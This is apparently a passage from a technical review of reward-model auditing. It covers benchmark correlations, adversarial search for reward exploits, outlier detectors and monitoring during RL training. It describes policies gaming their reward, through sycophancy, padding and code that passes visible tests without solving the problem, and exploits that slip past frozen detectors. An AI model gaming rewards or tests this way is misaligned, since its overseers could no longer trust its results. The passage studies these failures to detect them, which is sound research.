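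The answers in a public benchmark usually do not come from the policy that developers want to optimise. RewardBench 2, for example, uses answers from 20 different models. Wen and colleagues found that auditing a reward model on the policy's own answers did not predict best-of-n results better than auditing it on other models' answers. The correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own answers and 0.68 to 0.70 with answers from three other models. For PPO, however, the policy's own answers gave the highest correlation, 0.65 against 0.53 to 0.60.

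Benchmark results do not consistently correlate better with best-of-n performance than with PPO performance either. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on five answers per question instead of two, the correlation was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. RewardBench 2 and RewardMATH, a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, also use more than two answers per question. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what individual users want. It reports a Spearman correlation of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, but with only six reward models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking could account for the difference.

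Another possible explanation is that some reward models give nearly the same score to all of a policy's answers. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that such low variance slows reinforcement learning even if the ranking is right. Dividing all the scores by ten does not affect best-of-n, but it makes policy gradient without a penalty take ten times as long. If developers stop after a fixed number of steps, an accurate reward model with low variance will appear worse. This is a failure to learn, not a Goodhart effect, and an auditor could detect it before training by scoring several of the policy's answers to each question.

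The best reward model may also depend on the policy. In the example with the mediocre answer, the same mistake would matter much less if the policy already gave the best answer most of the time. The losses from mismatched models in the RewardBench 2 experiments also suggest that the policy matters. A leaderboard with one score per reward model cannot be right for two policies with different best reward models. The correlation of 0.87 does not test whether the best reward model changes with the policy, because all 113 reward models chose among answers from the same policy.

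Departure from the audited distribution is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but these studies do not isolate its effect. A better test would use the same reward models, policy and judge for both methods, compare them at several levels of optimisation, and control for the variance of the scores.

### What small samples can show

The number of reward models limits how much each study can establish. If benchmark scores and policy results were unrelated, the standard error of a rank correlation over N reward models would be 1/√(N − 1).

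| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Judge of success | Correlation with accuracy | Standard error if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Results level off | 0.25 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-n | Another of the ten | 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
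| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO | Another of the ten | 0.61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO, four policies | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, some negative | 0.29 |
| Lai and colleagues | Probably 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.45 |

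The range for Wen and colleagues reflects their reuse of the same ten reward models across 90 pairs. Even the 113 reward models are not fully independent, since many share a base model or training data.

With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.61, as Wen and colleagues found for PPO, a sample of 13 would give a value below 0.4 about one time in five. Chance could therefore explain much of the difference between their result and Shang and colleagues'. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between Shang and colleagues' result and 0.87, because a true correlation that high would give a value below 0.4 well under 1 per cent of the time. The four policies are not four independent tests, because they were all trained with the same 13 reward models.

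Ma and colleagues defend their small sample of reward models by noting that they measured each one's accuracy on roughly a thousand comparisons per subject area. This makes each accuracy estimate fairly precise, but it does not show that a seventh or eighth reward model would fit the same pattern. Values of 0.26 and 0.37 also do not support their description of the benchmark as strongly correlated with policy quality.

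### Why the top of a leaderboard disappoints

A leaderboard score is itself a proxy for how useful a reward model will be in training. Choosing the top-scoring reward model is best-of-n selection, so it has the same kind of regressional error as choosing the top-scoring answer.

If score and usefulness are jointly normal, the winner's expected lead in usefulness is its lead in score multiplied by their correlation, with both leads measured in standard deviations, as it is for answers. The highest of 113 scores is on average 2.55 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected usefulness is therefore 2.2 standard deviations above average with a correlation of 0.87, but only 1.0 with a correlation of 0.4. In the table of human votes, Athene-RM-70B was the right choice, but its lead shrank from 1.7 standard deviations above average in accuracy to 1.5 for its policy.

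Part of the error comes from the limited number of questions and would shrink if more were added. A strong reward model's score on RewardBench 2 has a standard error of about 1.1 points, mostly because the areas with the fewest questions count as much as the others. The top eight entries in the paper lie within two points of each other. If eight reward models were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the top score would be 1.6 points too high on average.

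The rest of the error would remain however many examples the benchmark had, because the benchmark doesn't measure exactly what matters for training a particular policy. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct really were more accurate on RewardBench 2, but they were the wrong choice for training a Tulu policy with PPO.

Researchers face the same problem when they choose a metric for a benchmark. Frick and colleagues compared seven metrics in seven categories of human-preference prompts, or 49 combinations in all. With nine reward models, the best of 49 independent and useless metrics would typically have a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. Their metrics overlap a good deal, so the inflation is probably smaller, but a new set of reward models would probably give a correlation below 0.77. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted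 the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This makes sense if policies exploit weak spots, but that result was also the best of several options.

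## Audits that search for failures or follow the policy

A benchmark contains only the answers its makers collected, so it can miss the high-scoring answers that optimisation produces. An auditor can narrow this gap by running an optimiser against the reward model and studying what it finds, or by continuing to check the policy's answers as training changes them.

### Training a policy to find errors

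Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a search policy, which they call the Hacker, to find errors in a frozen reward model. A much smaller network, the Auditor, learns to detect the answers that exploit those errors. The search policy starts as an ordinary fine-tuned language model, and PPO trains it to maximise

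score + 0.5 × ln A − 0.1 × KL divergence,

where A is the detector's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. Since ln A is zero when A is 1 and falls steeply as A approaches zero, the best answers for the search policy score highly and also look genuine. The KL term keeps the text readable.

The detector takes the activations of the reward model's second-to-last layer as input, not the text. Its genuine examples are preferred answers from the preference data, which Beigi and colleagues also check against a measure of real performance on the task. Its examples of exploits come from the search policy. Some of that policy's high-scoring answers are good, so a filter calculates (1 − C) × G for each answer to pick out the suspicious ones.

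G is the new answer's score lead over the preferred answer, divided by the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. C is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the other from the rejected answer to the new one. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the new one 4, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, the new answer goes further in the direction the annotators preferred, and the filter gives it 0.2. If C is 0.1, its extra score comes from something else, and the filter gives it 1.8.

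The two networks train in turns. The detector also trains on up to 1,000 earlier exploits that it failed to flag, so that it can still detect them later. In a second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the detector and train a new policy on score × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its score, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4 per cent. This works only for positive scores, because a small A would raise a negative score towards zero. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry–Luce score is arbitrary, so developers have to choose it carefully.

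The multiplied score is a poor target for the search itself, because good answers earn a high multiplied score too. When Beigi and colleagues used it as the target, the share of the search policy's answers that they could verify as exploits fell from 71 to 44 per cent.

They tested the method on three base models and three known failures: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code gaming (passing the visible tests without solving the problem). The table gives the main comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B.

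| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Held-out coding tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM, a compressed reward model | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
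| Reward model retrained on the search policy's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Full method with detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Among the trained policies, the full method has the best result in every column except helpfulness, where plain PPO is slightly ahead. Results for the other two base models are similar, though the main results include no measure of spread.

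The second-to-last row separates the search's contribution from the detector's. Retraining the reward model on the search policy's answers achieved 64 to 85 per cent of the full method's improvement over plain PPO on the three failures. InfoRM achieved 54 to 77 per cent without those answers, so the search data helped, but less than the first comparison suggests.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the detector's advantage to the fact that it works throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model. But the detector is also frozen in the second stage, so the multiplied score is another fixed proxy. The final policy still gamed 18.4 per cent of the coding problems, up from 3.8 per cent before training, so some exploits already get past the detector.

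This kind of search can reach extremal and causal failures, because the search policy may produce answers that no annotator has seen or add a feature for a new reason. It also tests a limited kind of adversarial failure, since the answers adapt to the detector. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help against biases in the preference data. The method requires access to the reward model's internals and took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

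### Exploits that the search did not find

A detector that recognises only the exploits it was trained on adds little to a list of known problems. Beigi and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The detector averaged 0.82 on the kind of failure it was trained on.

They then trained detectors on one kind of failure and tested them on another. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and excessive length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 whenever code gaming was either the training or the test failure. The detector therefore recognises some exploits that its search did not find, but apparently only if they resemble those it did find.

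Training with a mismatched detector can look more successful than it is. A detector trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, though it was little better than chance at recognising code gaming. In the main experiment with Llama-2-7B, where the rate under plain PPO was also close to 61.3 per cent, an ordinary KL penalty lowered it to 47.9 per cent. Both reductions could be the result of weakening the reward more or less indiscriminately.

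Exploitation itself spread more easily from one kind to another. A search policy trained only on code gaming was sycophantic in 58.7 per cent of cases, up from 36.2, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. An auditor who has searched for one kind of exploit should not assume that the policy will use only that kind.

The detector would also be less useful as an alarm if exploits are rare. On high-scoring answers, its false positive and false negative rates were both roughly 5 to 9 per cent. Suppose both are 5 per cent and 1 per cent of answers are exploits. The detector would then flag about 6 per cent of all answers, and five out of six flags would be false alarms. Real performance may be worse. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85, but the AUC measured for the three failures was 0.79 to 0.84, so the two sets of figures must come from different test answers.

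### Outliers in a compressed reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for exploits without training on any examples of them. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short code and calculates the score from that code. Training pushes the code to predict the annotators' preference while keeping as little other information about the answer as possible.

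To monitor a policy, the auditor calculates the mean and covariance of the codes of the reference policy's answers, then measures how far each new answer lies from that mean, giving more weight to directions in which the reference answers vary little. If the reference codes are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and the auditor can flag any answer with a p-value below 0.01, which includes about 1 per cent of the reference policy's own answers. When the policy was trained against a standard reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and rose sharply later, as the policy's answers got worse.

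This monitoring needs no new labels, but it works only with the codes of the specially trained model. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to the compression, which removes irrelevant information. The number of dimensions may matter too. If an exploit shifts an answer along a single direction, random variation in the other directions hides the shift. For the test to flag half of such answers, the shift must be at least 5.4 standard deviations with 64 independent dimensions and 14.6 with 4,096. The detector of Beigi and colleagues can use a standard reward model because it learns from labelled exploits which directions matter.

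Miao and colleagues had no gold reward, so their evidence that outliers are exploits is weaker than it would be with one. GPT-4 labelled the exploits, using guidelines that listed known symptoms such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The results therefore show that outliers match familiar failures, but not whether unfamiliar failures are also outliers.

The method is best suited to extremal effects, since it measures how far an answer departs from the reference policy's answers. It can miss a causal effect that leaves each answer looking ordinary. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of the reference policy's answers named a source. If training made every answer name a source, few answers would be outliers, though the average code would shift. A good answer of a new kind could also trigger a false alarm.

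One of their comparisons is direct evidence about static audits. With Mistral-7B, the standard reward model had accuracies of 73.7 and 73.6 per cent on the two held-out sets, and InfoRM had 73.6 and 73.4. Yet when GPT-4 compared the policies trained with each on helpfulness questions, it preferred the InfoRM policy 75.5 per cent of the time and the standard model's policy 8.6 per cent, with the rest ties. InfoRM scored only slightly higher on RewardBench, with 72.1 per cent to the standard model's 70.0.

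### Fresh labels on the current policy's answers

Developers can also pause training, collect new labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate how much this helps. Suppose k rounds together cover a distance d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Each round covers d/k and raises the gold reward by (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

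R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Compared with a single round, relabelling adds βd ln k and leaves the α term unchanged. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting regressional error and attribute β mostly to extremal error, so they conclude that relabelling reduces the extremal effect but not the regressional one.

With the earlier illustrative values, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold reward from a single round peaks at 0.90, at 20 nats. Four rounds over the same distance would give 2.14. They could also go further, to a peak of 3.59 at 321 nats, because each round could cover the distance at which a single round peaks.

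The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and that the distances d add up across rounds, as the growth of KL divergence in the experiments suggested. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the curve must fail at very short distances. Otherwise, enough rounds would produce any gold reward at any distance. For normally distributed gold rewards with a variance of one, the gain at distance d cannot exceed √2 × d, which is 6.3 in the example. The formula exceeds that limit after about 430 rounds.

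The conclusion about regressional error follows almost directly from these assumptions. If α is constant, every new reward model is as noisy as the last. But developers who add the new labels to the old ones would have more data in each round, which should reduce the noise. The second assumption also matters, because if KL divergences added up instead of their square roots, k rounds would multiply the α term by √k.

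The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues supports the formula's main prediction. Relabelling is less reliable against causal effects such as padding, because the auditor also needs unpadded answers for comparison, for example from controlled edits or the reference policy. Collecting more labels from the same annotators does not remove their shared biases.

Labels are the main expense, because keeping the reward model equally good in every round presumably requires a large new sample each time. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) say in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that retraining the whole reward model in every round also takes too much computation. They propose updating only a small part of it, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input and no new labels. For each question, the update treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring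 one as rejected.

In their experiments, this raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, so it may improve training. But it cannot replace an audit, because an exploit that the reward model overrates is likely to get the highest score, and the update will then use it as the preferred answer.

### Monitoring during training

Monitoring compares the proxy with some measure of the true reward at regular points in a training run. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this in *Better Call Reward* while training Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a fixed rule, not a learned model. It was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3), and it ignored whether the answer was right.

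They measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three early points in a run of 476 steps.

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

If these figures are nats for whole answers, a policy cannot lose a third of its accuracy while its KL divergence stays below 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K changes the probability of any event by at most √(K/2). For K = 0.00725, that limit is 6 percentage points, but accuracy fell by almost 17 points between steps 15 and 45.

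Chance could explain part of the fall, which is 14 questions and has a standard error of about 7 points. The more likely explanation is that the KL figures are averages per token, which software for this kind of training commonly reports. Answers averaged 136 tokens at step 5, so 0.00725 per token is about 1 nat per answer, roughly the same as best-of-6.

Even so, 1 nat is very little for reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold reward fell below zero only beyond about 200 nats, so a threshold taken from that experiment would have given no warning here. Gao and colleagues point out that a well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour considerably within a small KL budget. If the developers know its units, a KL reading therefore puts a limit on how much a policy can have changed, but it does not show whether the change was for the better.

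By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent, mainly because the policy had stopped giving a final yes or no. The share of answers in the required format fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. The prompt asked for the verdict at the end, and answers had grown to the limit of 256 tokens, so the limit may have cut the verdict off. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether this was the cause or the policy had learned not to commit to an answer. The run used only one random seed.

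A static audit could have exposed the flaw before training with a single controlled edit, because removing the final yes or no from an answer leaves the reward almost unchanged. An auditor can choose that edit by reading the rule, but finding the right edit is much harder with a learned reward model.

Their own warning score worked poorly. It measured how much an answer looked like a lawyer's, using the same three features as the reward, and it depended mostly on length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as answers filled the available space, and then no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A useful monitor must measure something that the proxy does not reward. Counting the answers that ended in a yes or no would have revealed most of this failure without any legal expertise.

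Monitoring true accuracy can reveal a decline from any of the four Goodhart effects, as long as the labels are right and the policy behaves the same way on the monitored questions as on others. It does not identify the cause. Monitoring takes little effort when a program can check the answers, but much more when people must judge them. Reliably detecting a fall from 50 to 45 per cent takes about 1,600 independently sampled questions at each of the two points compared. Developers who use the results to decide when to stop optimizing are also selecting on the monitored questions, so they need separate questions for a final check.

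### Extrapolating from a fixed sample

An auditor who keeps a fixed sample can try to predict the rare cases it does not contain. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for harmful outputs of language models. A test with a few hundred prompts may produce no harmful output, even though some of the prompts may be much more likely to produce one than others. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate p, the probability that a given prompt produces the harmful output, and study how the largest p grows with the number of prompts.

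They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is nearly linear in ψ in the extreme tail. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

Suppose the largest p is about one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The logarithm of p has shrunk by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the largest p is therefore 0.2 per cent among 10,000 prompts and 1.7 per cent among 100,000.

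Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. This is good evidence for modelling the tail separately. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. Jones and colleagues note that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular sample because they rely on ten values.

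They did not test reward models, but an auditor could apply the same idea to the largest errors in a labelled sample. This could reveal signs of heavy-tailed noise, or of an extremal effect that grows steadily towards the top of the range. It adds almost no work to a static audit, though measuring the errors still requires accurate judgements of the true reward.

The forecast is accurate only if the line continues beyond the sample. In the earlier example with normal noise, suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a string of characters that adds 20 points. An audit of 4,000 answers will probably include none of these. A line through its ten largest errors would then predict that one answer in 100,000 has an error above about 3 points, when the true figure is about 21.

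Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in the test and in later use come from the same distribution. The corresponding condition for answers holds for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, which can turn a one-in-a-billion answer under the reference policy into the usual one.
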